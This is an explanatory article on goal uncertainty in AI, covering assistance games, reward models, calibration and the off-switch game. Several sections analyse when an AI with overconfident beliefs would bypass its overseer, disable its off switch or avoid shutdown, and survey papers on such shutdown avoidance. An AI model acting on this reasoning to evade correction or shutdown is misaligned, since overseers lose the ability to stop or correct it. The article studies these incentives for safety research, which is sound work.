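# Premature certainty about human intent and how to keep appropriate uncertainty over goals

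## What does it mean for a machine to be uncertain about what people want?

Goal uncertainty is an approach to designing artificial intelligence in which a system treats what a person wants as unknown and estimates it from evidence. More usually, designers write down an objective and the system maximises it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the worry about that practice to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be very sure of any purpose they put into a machine they cannot easily interrupt. Such confidence is often unjustified. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Estimating the goal avoids some errors of this sort, but the machine must then act before the evidence is complete. It will ignore correction if it settles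 on one interpretation too early, yet it has to settle eventually to be useful.

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an office request. A user asks an assistant to polish a memo for tomorrow's review. "Review" could mean a board meeting or an engineering postmortem, where a team works out why something failed. One assistant silently assumes the board meeting and writes a memo with strategic framing and crisp requests. When the user explains that the memo is for a postmortem on a failed rollout, the assistant adds root causes, but the draft still plays the failure down because it keeps the structure meant for directors. A second assistant keeps both readings open, asks which review the user means, and then writes the memo from scratch based on the answer. Both assistants may have thought the board meeting more likely, but only the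 second took the other possibility into account before writing.

### The goal as a hidden quantity

Researchers represent what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how much the person wants them. The machine cannot observe this rule, so it lists candidates, labelled $\theta$, and gives each a probability. Its probabilities before seeing any evidence are called the prior, and its probabilities afterwards are called the posterior. To update the prior into the posterior, the machine needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's goals produce their actions and words.

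The commonest human model is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, human. Such a person usually picks the better option but sometimes slips, and slips less often when the options are far apart. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, slightly simplified, the probability of choosing option $c$ from a set $C$ is

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c;\theta)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(c';\theta)}}$$

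The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows mistakes disappear.

Suppose the assistant with the memo starts at 70% for the board meeting and 30% for the postmortem. It shows the user two opening paragraphs, one on strategy and one on why the rollout failed, and the user picks the one about the failure. Let the fitting paragraph be worth 1 under each reading and the other worth 0, and let $\beta = 2$. A user with a postmortem in mind would then make this choice 88% of the time, and a user with a board meeting in mind 12% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales:

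$$P(\text{postmortem} \mid \text{choice}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.88}{0.30 \times 0.88 + 0.70 \times 0.12} \approx 0.76$$

One click raised the postmortem's probability from 30% to 76%, but the size of this increase depends heavily on the assistant's assumed value of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same click would raise the probability only to 41%, and with $\beta = 5$, to 98%.

A more rational human can be less informative. In a simulated navigation task, with an algorithm playing the human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that demonstrations taught a robot best when the robot assumed an intermediate amount of noise in the human's behaviour. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing, while one that assumes perfection can infer which path is best but not by how much, which leaves many reward functions that fit the same path.

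The main reason to keep a whole distribution over reward functions is that several of them can explain the same behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a four-state example in which an expert keeps returning to one part of a small network. At least three quite different reward functions explain this behaviour equally well, so any method that returns a single answer has to pick among them on grounds other than the evidence.

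The posterior after one observation serves as the prior for the next. In the flight-booking task of *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), an assistant recommends a flight, sees which one the user preferred, updates its belief about the user's hidden taste and carries that belief into the next round. Other behavior can also serve as evidence. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice to have it stop where it is rather than continue, so the robot should lower its estimate of how much the person values what it was about to do. CLIPS, the system in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), combines a person's words with their actions, which helps resolve ambiguities in both.

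### The assistance game

So far the person has been a source of data. An assistance game makes the person a player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, with these parts:

- a set of world states $S$, and a rule $T$ for how actions change the state
- a set of actions for the human, $A^H$, and another for the robot, $A^R$
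- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, of which the human alone observes the true one, $\theta$
- one reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which pays both players the same
- a starting distribution $P_0$ over states and goals, and a discount factor $\gamma$ for later rewards

Both players know $P_0$, and each sees what the other does. Because the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, though nobody wrote teaching or learning into the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its posterior over $\theta$.

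The older procedure, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from watching someone, and a later step maximises it. Taken literally, this means a robot that watches a person's morning routine may learn to seek coffee for itself. That flaw is easy to fix, but a deeper problem is that the procedure assumes the person behaves as if nobody were watching.

A toy example from the 2016 paper shows the loss this can cause. A human values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 1.02, while making one of each earns 1.00. But if the robot starts out treating all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and assumes the human is simply making what she values most, two staples tell it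 only that $\theta$ is below one half. It estimates $\theta$ at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. Had the human made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by giving up 0.02 at the start to show the robot that she values the two about equally. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

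The robot has to treat the human's behaviour as a message about their goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that, as a result, how an action changes the robot's belief depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done with other goals.

It is unclear how far this definition can guide real systems. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as mainly an analytical tool. He thought the inference methods of the time could not track the uncertainty that a dangerous system would need. Early examples had at most around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, then trained an assistant to help build houses in the game Minecraft, with over $10^{400}$ possible houses. A simulated builder needed about 200 block placements and removals alone and 158 with the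 assistant, and the pair finished more of the house. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant's help. When a player broke one block of a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. This is good evidence that a large number of possible goals does not by itself make the approach unworkable, though anyone can score a house by counting wrong blocks, and tasks such as writing a memo have no such simple measure.

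Computation also limits how well a machine can assist. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the assistance game that approach $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

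### Reward models and pairwise comparisons

Most language-model assistants learn from people in a different way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these marks, meaning a neural network that scores answers, and then train the assistant to score highly. The link between scores and marks is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

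$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

This is the same noisily rational model of the human, with two options and $\beta$ absorbed into the scale of the scores. A gap of 1 between the scores means annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these percentages.

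So the human model is the same as in the Bayesian treatment, but the usual fitting procedure keeps much less information. Jeon and colleagues note that the full Bayesian update is often intractable, so reward learning commonly uses the single set of network weights that makes the observed choices most probable. This gives each answer one score and keeps no record of which other scores would have fitted nearly as well. Laidlaw and colleagues add that training an assistant to produce highly rated single replies discourages it from asking questions or hedging.

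### When an average is enough

Collapsing the posterior to one reward function sometimes loses nothing. Consider the memo again, with a 76% probability that it is for a postmortem and a 24% probability that it is for the board, and suppose the conversation ends after the assistant writes one draft. A frank draft is worth 10 if the memo is for a postmortem and −40 if it is for the board. A draft written for the board is worth 10 if the memo is for the board and 0 if it is for a postmortem. A plain factual draft is worth 5 in either case.

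An assistant that commits to the likelier reading writes the frank draft, whose average reward is $0.76 \times 10 - 0.24 \times 40 = -2$. The board draft averages 2.4 and the plain draft 5, so the plain draft is the right choice, and an assistant that averages the reward over both readings would write it. But once the assistant has the averages, it no longer needs the probabilities. A machine with no uncertainty, whose reward function scored the frank, board and plain drafts at −2, 2.4 and 5, would make the same choice.

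Ramachandran and Amir proved that this holds for whole plans. A plan's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it visits, and the weights depend on the plan and the world but not on the goal. Averaging the total over possible goals therefore gives the same result as averaging each state's reward first and then taking the weighted sum. So under a fixed belief about the goal, the best plan is the best plan for the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the result to a robot that has finished learning and now works alone.

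Everything hangs on the belief being fixed. Once the assistant can ask, watch or receive a correction, it can choose differently after different answers, and the average no longer carries what it needs. The value of information measures the difference. It is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it:

$$\text{VoI} = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta) \mid o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)]$$

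Here $o$ is the answer or other observation, and $a$ is the action. Before subtracting the burden of getting the observation, the quantity is never negative, because a rational decision-maker can always ignore the observation. In the memo example, a truthful answer to "which review?" lets the assistant write a draft worth 10 instead of one worth 5, so the question is worth 5 minus the bother to the user. The machine with the averaged scores would assign the same question a value of zero, because it has no alternatives for an answer to distinguish between.

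The value of information can also differ between two cases with the same amount of uncertainty. Suppose the human in the stationery example makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below one third, and one of each when it lies in the middle third. After seeing two staples, the robot still does not know $\theta$, but 90 staples is the best order for every remaining value, so learning more would be worth nothing. After seeing one of each, the robot is left with an equally wide range of values, and its best order is 50 of each, worth 50 on average. Learning $\theta$ exactly would raise that average to 53.3, a gain of 3.3.

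A user's correction can supply the same information after the assistant has acted. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes what an assistant may learn from the user's reaction to a first attempt in the value of acting. The off-switch game, summarised in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), applies the same reasoning to shutdown. A robot that is unsure of the human's goals can have reason to leave its off switch working.

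### What more data can and cannot remove

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. An estimate of that figure has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with ten comparisons, and about 1.5 with a thousand. This part of the uncertainty, which statisticians call epistemic, comes from ignorance and shrinks with more data. But more data would not push the 60% itself towards 100%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from variation in the answers people give.

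A 60–40 split between A and B can come about in two ways. Everyone may slightly prefer A but sometimes choose B by mistake, or six people in ten may firmly want A and four firmly want B, with no mistakes. A Bradley–Terry model fits the same score gap, about 0.4, in both cases, but the right response differs. If people firmly disagree, asking a particular user once is enough to learn what that user wants, whereas asking more annotators would never settle it. If everyone shares the same slight preference and answers noisily, one more answer from the user gives the assistant little information. Asking the same person the same question several times can distinguish the two cases, but collecting one comparison from each of many people cannot.

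Preferences may also change over time. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the human's goal can change from round to round, so even a large amount of old evidence can become outdated. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that doubt about which utility function a person has differs from doubt about whether the person has one. A posterior over reward functions represents only the first kind of doubt and assumes that the person has a utility function. Under misspecification, when no candidate on the learner's list describes how the data really arise, the posterior still assigns those candidates probabilities that sum to one.

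### Calibration and premature certainty

A system is calibrated if, for every probability $p$, the interpretations to which it assigns probability $p$ are correct in a fraction $p$ of cases. Calibration is a property of many cases together, so no single memo can confirm or refute it. A calibrated system can still be poorly informed. If seven in ten such memos are for boards, an assistant that always answers "70% board" is perfectly calibrated, even though it ignores everything else the user has written.

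Some methods aim for a weaker guarantee that is easier to achieve. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. A language model scores the robot's options, and the method keeps every option that scores above a cut-off, which is set using 400 example scenarios with known answers. If more than one option remains, the robot asks for help. The cut-off ensures that the remaining options include the right one at a rate the user chose in advance, even when the language model's scores are badly calibrated. This guarantee holds on average across new situations of the same kind as the examples, not for each situation individually.

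Premature certainty is having more confidence in one interpretation of a person's goals than the evidence supports. Let $p$ be the probability of an interpretation given a sound prior, an accurate model of the person and the evidence so far, and let $q$ be the confidence that the system states or acts on. Certainty is premature when $q$ exceeds $p$. An assistant that guessed "board meeting" with full confidence was premature even if the memo was for the board. Acting on the likelier reading may be justified if the assistant still treats the other as possible.

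Few assistants state a $q$, so observers often have to infer it from behaviour. With the rewards above, the frank draft beats the plain one only if the postmortem is more than 90% likely. An assistant that shares those rewards and writes the frank draft without asking is acting as if that probability were above 90%, when its evidence supports 76%. Lin and colleagues also use behaviour to define "early posterior collapse", but their term is narrower. It requires both that the assistant act as though it had settled on one reading before the user resolved the ambiguity, and that the rejected reading keep shaping the output after the user corrects it.

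Bayes' rule shows why the early error can outlast a correction. With $\beta = 2$, each choice that favours the postmortem multiplies its odds by about 7.4. If the assistant began at 70% for the board, one such choice makes the postmortem more likely. If it began at 99.9%, that takes four choices. If it began at exactly 100%, no number of choices is enough, because the postmortem's odds started at zero and multiplying them cannot raise them.

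## Why would uncertainty make a machine accept correction?

A machine that has settled on the wrong goal does less damage if people can stop it. But a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent that, because shutdown usually leaves the goal unmet. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a machine has a reason to leave its off switch working if it is unsure what the human wants and treats the human's decision to press the switch as evidence of what they want.

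### The off-switch game

The game is a small assistance game about one possible action, which is worth $U$ to the human. The machine has only a probability distribution over $U$. It moves first and has three options:

- act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch
- tell the human what it plans to do, and wait
- switch itself off

If the machine waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Shutdown is worth 0, whoever causes it.

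| Machine's move | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the machine off |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $U$ | $U$ |
| Wait | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In the model, the machine decides whether the human can stop it. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the aim was to study a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so the model has to give the machine a way to bypass it.

Suppose an email assistant has drafted a reply to a client. Sending the reply is worth 10 if the user would want it sent and −20 if not, and the assistant assigns probability $p$ to the user wanting it sent. Sending it without asking is worth $10p - 20(1-p)$ on average, and discarding it is worth 0. If the assistant shows the draft and waits, a user who makes no mistakes will approve a good reply and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth $10p$. At $p = 0.7$, sending at once yields 1 and waiting yields 7. At $p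 = 0.99$, they yield 9.7 and 9.9. The gain from waiting falls from 6 to 0.2 as the assistant becomes more confident, but it is still positive.

### Why waiting is never worse with a rational human

In this game, a rational human allows every action worth at least 0 and stops every action worth less. Waiting for such a human yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise, which is $\max(U, 0)$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, this is at least as much as acting would yield ($U$) and at least as much as switching off would yield (0). Since this is true for every value of $U$, it is also true on average:

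$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

So waiting is never worse than the best alternative. It is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Compared with acting, waiting avoids the losses from bad actions. Compared with switching off, it keeps the gains from good ones. The machine's incentive to wait, $\Delta$, is the smaller of these two advantages:

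$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0)\big\}$$

In the email example, waiting is worth $20(1-p)$ more than sending and $10p$ more than discarding. The incentive to wait is largest, at about 6.7, when $p = 2/3$ and sending and discarding have the same expected value.

This is another example of the value of information, because the human's decision reveals whether $U$ is positive before the machine acts. A machine that is already certain of $U$ learns nothing about it by waiting. At $p = 1$, sending and waiting both yield 10, so even the slightest chance of a mistaken veto makes sending better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the machine is certain of $U$, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational.

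The human's decision also has to depend on $U$. If the user approved or stopped replies by flipping a coin, waiting would yield 0.5 at $p = 0.7$, compared with 1 for sending. More generally, if the human allows the action with a fixed probability $q$, waiting yields $q\,\mathbb{E}[U]$. This lies between the value of acting and the value of switching off, so waiting never beats both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with earlier work on the shutdown problem, in which researchers tried to add an off switch to a machine with a given utility function. At best, they could make the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

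### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, whether the reply is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.95 \times 10p - 0.05 \times 20(1-p) = 10.5p - 1$$

At $p = 0.7$, waiting yields 6.35, still far better than the 1 from sending at once. But at $p = 0.99$, waiting yields about 9.4 and sending yields 9.7, so the assistant sends the reply without asking, as it does whenever $p$ is above about 0.974. As the assistant becomes more confident, it expects fewer bad replies for the user to catch, while the user still stops 5% of the good ones.

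The range of beliefs at which the assistant waits shrinks as the user becomes less reliable:

| User's error rate | Assistant waits when $p$ is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 and 1 |
| 1% | 0.020 and 0.995 |
| 5% | 0.095 and 0.974 |
| 10% | 0.182 and 0.947 |
| 20% | 0.333 and 0.889 |
| 50% | never strictly better |

A machine is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler could not judge whether something was wrong. But a machine with unjustified confidence would apply the same reasoning to a competent adult.

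For a more general result, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the machine's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the human allows an action worth $U$ with probability $\pi(U)$. The incentive to wait is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$, the slope of $\pi$, measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when the action gets slightly better, so its average measures how responsive the human is. $C$ is a correction, meaning the human overrules what the machine would have done alone. A correction is a veto if the machine expects the action to be good, and permission to go ahead if it expects the action to be bad.

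The formula follows from an identity for bell curves, $\mathbb{E}[U\pi(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$. The left-hand side is the value of waiting. Without the human, the machine would get $\mu$ if $\mu$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Subtracting that amount from the right-hand side gives $\Delta$.

The term $|\mu|\,P(C)$ is the expected loss from corrections if they were unrelated to the action's value, since each one would replace the machine's best guess with something worth $|\mu|$ less on average. The term $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$ is the benefit from the human tending to stop bad actions and allow good ones. It grows with the machine's uncertainty and with the human's responsiveness to the action's value.

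For example, suppose the human is rational, the machine's estimate is 10 and the standard deviation is also 10. The benefit term is 2.42 and the cost term is 1.59, so the incentive to wait is 0.83. Halving the standard deviation to 5 changes the terms to 0.27 and 0.23 and reduces the incentive by about 95%, to 0.04.

For a noisily rational human, the average slope equals $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)(1-\pi(U))]$, where $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. The slope is zero when $\beta$ is zero, and close to zero when the human almost always gives the same answer. For example, a machine gets no information from asking a manager who approves every request.

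### Which mistakes matter

A bell curve is a poor description of the email assistant's belief, which has only two possible values. People's mistakes need not follow the noisily rational pattern either. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions and reduce the machine's choice to five numbers. These are the probability $p$ that the action is good, the average gain $g$ if it is, the average loss $l$ if it is not, and the human's chance of deciding correctly about a good action ($r_+$) and about a bad one ($r_-$). Waiting is worth

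$$p\,r_+\,g - (1-p)(1-r_-)\,l$$

while acting is worth $pg - (1-p)l$. Waiting is therefore better than acting when

$$(1-p)\,r_-\,l > p\,(1-r_+)\,g$$

In other words, the losses the human would prevent must be larger than the gains the human would wrongly block.

A confident machine therefore expects to lose more from a user who sometimes stops good actions than from one who equally often misses bad ones. Suppose the email assistant is 97% confident, so that sending at once yields 9.1. If the user stops one good reply in ten but catches every bad one, waiting yields 8.7 and the assistant bypasses the user. If the user never stops a good reply but misses one bad one in ten, waiting yields 9.6 and the assistant waits. Even if this second user missed half of the bad replies, waiting would never be worse than sending. So a machine that expects to be right has more reason to bypass an overcautious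 supervisor than a lax one. This is a drawback in dangerous settings, where people may want a supervisor who stops anything doubtful.

To apply standard game theory, Wängberg and colleagues model a human who errs as someone who sometimes tries to get the worst outcome. This is counterintuitive, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, but it does not change the calculation, because with only two options the wrong choice is also the worst one.

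A bigger limitation is that the formula multiplies an average error rate by an average gain or loss. This is exact only if the error rate doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose half of all good replies are worth 1 and half are worth 19, and the user mistakenly stops 40% of the minor ones but none of the important ones. The average error rate is 20% and the average gain is 10, so the formula gives an average loss of 2 per good reply from mistaken vetoes. The actual loss is 0.2. If users are more careful when more is at stake, the formula makes waiting look worse than it is.

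### Too much confidence and too much doubt

The machine decides whether to wait based on its own belief, but the human's payoff depends on how often such actions turn out well. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7 that the user wants the reply sent, but the assistant believes 0.99. If the user errs 5% of the time, the assistant sends the reply without waiting and expects to gain 9.7. Sending actually gains 1 on average, while waiting would have gained 6.35. The premature certainty leaves the user worse off by an average of 5.35 per reply and removes the step at which the user could have noticed the problem.

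The opposite mistake does much less harm here. If the evidence supports 0.99 but the assistant believes 0.7, it waits and gets about 9.4 instead of 9.7.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers should make machines as uncertain as possible by modelling a designer who builds a machine for unknown customers. The designer knows how much $U$ varies between customers, and the machine also gets a noisy estimate of $U$ from the customer it serves. Combining the two with Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior, but the designer can make the machine treat the customer's estimate as noisier than it is. This makes the machine less certain of $U$ and strengthens its incentive to wait.

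The machine was most valuable to customers when the standard deviation of its belief equalled that of the true posterior. More doubt than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful. This is expected, because no belief leads to better decisions on average than the true posterior when the prior and the human model are correct.

The loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from, because the user's veto can stop a bad action but doesn't help the machine find a good one. Suppose the email assistant has ten drafts, of which one is worth 10 and the others −20, and the user makes no mistakes. If the evidence points to the right draft 70% of the time, showing that draft yields 7 on average. An assistant that ignored the evidence and picked a draft at random would average 1, or 5 if there were only two drafts.

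### Learning what to be uncertain about

The machine in the original game starts with a belief, and Benavoli and colleagues add a step in which it learns that belief from the human. The human first sends the machine a set of comparisons, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5, from which the machine forms a posterior over the human's whole utility function. It then chooses between making a new recipe, keeping the old one, and leaving the decision to the human. The human's judgment is noisy, so they may pick the worse recipe when the two are close in value.

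They prove the following results about when the machine should defer:

| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is certain | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is never best |
| Machine is uncertain | Deferring is always best | Depends on how uncertain the machine is and how often the human errs |

So if the human sometimes errs, uncertainty is necessary for deference but doesn't guarantee it. Benavoli and colleagues get a similar result for a human who cannot tell two options apart when their values are close. There, a machine with no uncertainty has a reason to bypass the human only when the values are that close.

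A machine counts as "certain" here if it keeps only one estimate of the utility function, even if that estimate is wrong. A machine that has seen eight comparisons and stores only the curve that fits them best will never defer to a human who sometimes makes mistakes, even though eight comparisons are little evidence. This is a concern for reward models that give each answer a single score.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random utility function and 30 noisy comparisons. A machine that kept only the best-fitting utility function never deferred, which follows from the proof. Three other machines used different approximations of the full posterior, some much cruder than others. All three sometimes deferred, and their decisions differed little. This suggests that a rough measure of uncertainty can be enough to make a machine defer. However, the simulated machines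 were given the distribution from which the utility functions came, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in real applications.

They also argue that the human gains nothing by misreporting preferences, because the machine is trying to maximise the human's payoff. The argument does not hold in every assistance game. In the stationery example, the human did better by not acting on her slight preference for staples.

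The way a machine collects preferences can make people look less reliable than they are. Someone who cannot rank two options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a machine which assumes people can always rank their options will treat the switch as human error. The machine would then have less reason to defer to that person. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would avoid the mistake.

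### Hearing a correction and obeying it

Learning what the human thinks is different from deferring to the human. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a machine that defers gives up the option of hearing "no" and going ahead anyway. Suppose the email assistant starts at $p = 0.99$ and the user errs 5% of the time. If the user says no, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the reply is good from 99% to 84%. Sending it would still be worth about 5.2, so an assistant free to decide after hearing the answer would be willing to ask but would send the reply either way.

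A machine can stop deferring to people even when they rarely give misleading answers. In Neth's example, an assistant believes an expensive hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. It stops deferring once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. People can give misleading answers by mistake, but they also sometimes lie about what they want or deceive themselves.

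Neth argues that the off-switch game therefore moves the original problem instead of solving it. Designers make a machine uncertain because they cannot write down the right reward function, but then its deference depends on their giving it the right prior. This seems correct for any machine that follows the calculation exactly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a small block-building game in which a robot that starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape builds that shape whatever the human does.

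The proof that waiting is never worse also requires the machine to maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth notes that exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and that a machine designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes can prefer to avoid information. The game also assumes that asking has no drawbacks and that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a machine with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Finally, the game assumes that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources available, a machine might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

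Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He responds to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which states that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that this describes the agent's preferences before anyone asks it to stop. He argues that a request to stop is a credible sign that continuing could be catastrophic, and that an agent that cares about human preferences should update on it.

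Thorstad's argument works only for a machine that takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously from the start. Suppose a bad reply is worth −500 instead of −20. At $p = 0.99$, the email assistant would now wait, because waiting yields about 9.2 and sending yields 4.9. If the user said no, the chance that the reply was bad would rise to 16% and sending it would be worth about −72, so the assistant would stop. But if the assistant had initially put the chance of harm at one in a million, a "no" would raise it only to about one in 50,000, and the assistant would still send the reply.

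Another approach is to make obedience independent of the machine's estimates. In their second 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the machine's task, so that no gain on the task could outweigh it. Such a machine would also obey mistaken instructions, including the toddler's, unless its designers restricted who could give them.

The email example gives a rough idea of when such a rule is worth having. Suppose the assistant always had to show its draft and obey the user's answer. The rule would leave the user about 0.3 worse off whenever the assistant's 99% confidence was justified, and 5.35 better off whenever the right figure was 70%. The rule would therefore be better on average if more than about one in nineteen of the assistant's 99% beliefs should have been 70%.

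## When is it better to act than to ask?

In the off-switch game, waiting for a rational human is never worse than acting, partly because asking takes no time or effort. In practice, the user has to stop what they are doing, read the draft and reply, while the client waits. Once asking has these drawbacks, a machine that always asks is no longer the best assistant, even for a user who never makes a mistake. It should ask only when the answer is worth the interruption and delay.

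### The price of a question

The email assistant gains 10 from a reply that the user wants sent and loses 20 from one that the user does not, and $p$ is its probability that the user wants the reply sent. If the user never errs, asking prevents an average loss of $20(1-p)$ from bad replies. If each question costs $c$, asking is therefore better than sending when

$$20(1-p) > c$$

With $c = 0.5$, the two sides are equal at $p = 0.975$, and above that the assistant should send the reply without asking. Asking is better than discarding only if $10p > c$, so below $p = 0.05$ the assistant should drop the draft without asking. In general, if a good action gains $g$ and a bad one loses $l$, the assistant should ask when

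$$\frac{c}{g} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{l}$$

| Cost of asking | Assistant asks when $p$ is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 and 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.975 |
| 2 | 0.20 and 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 and 0.75 |
| 6.7 or more | never |

Mistaken answers narrow the range further. If the user answers wrongly 5% of the time and asking a question lowers the payoff by 0.5, the assistant should ask only when the probability is between about 0.14 and 0.95.

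*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this reasoning to work on the value of information by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) puts it in terms of expected regret, the average loss from taking the best available action instead of the one that full information would recommend. Uncertainty therefore matters most when mistakes are serious. At $p = 0.9$, the expected regret of sending is 2, so a question that loses 0.5 is worth asking. If a bad reply lost only 1 instead of 20, the expected regret would be 0.1 and the question would not be worth asking.

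How confident an assistant should be before acting without asking depends on the stakes and the burden of asking, so the simpler rule of asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed cut-off doesn't suit every situation. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares such cut-offs with a method that calculates what each question is worth. A language model assigns probabilities to the user's possible intentions, simulates the answers to each candidate question and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer. It asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and stops asking when no question is worth the burden.

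One test mixed a low-stakes guessing game about animals, where a correct answer was worth 1, with medical diagnosis, where it was worth 10. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average scores were:

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Its score | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
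| 0.05 | always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

No single cut-off was best at every penalty for asking, and the value-of-information method did best at the three lowest penalties without any tuning. At a penalty of 0.20, however, it did worse than an assistant that never asked. With accurate estimates this would not happen on average, because asking a question worth more than its penalty raises the expected score. The model's estimates of its questions' value were therefore probably too high. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diagnoses.

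The method can also lead to too few questions, because it evaluates each question on its own. Suppose the right action depends on whether two unknown facts match, and each fact is equally likely to be true or false. Either answer alone leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so neither question seems worth asking, even though both answers together would show which action is right.

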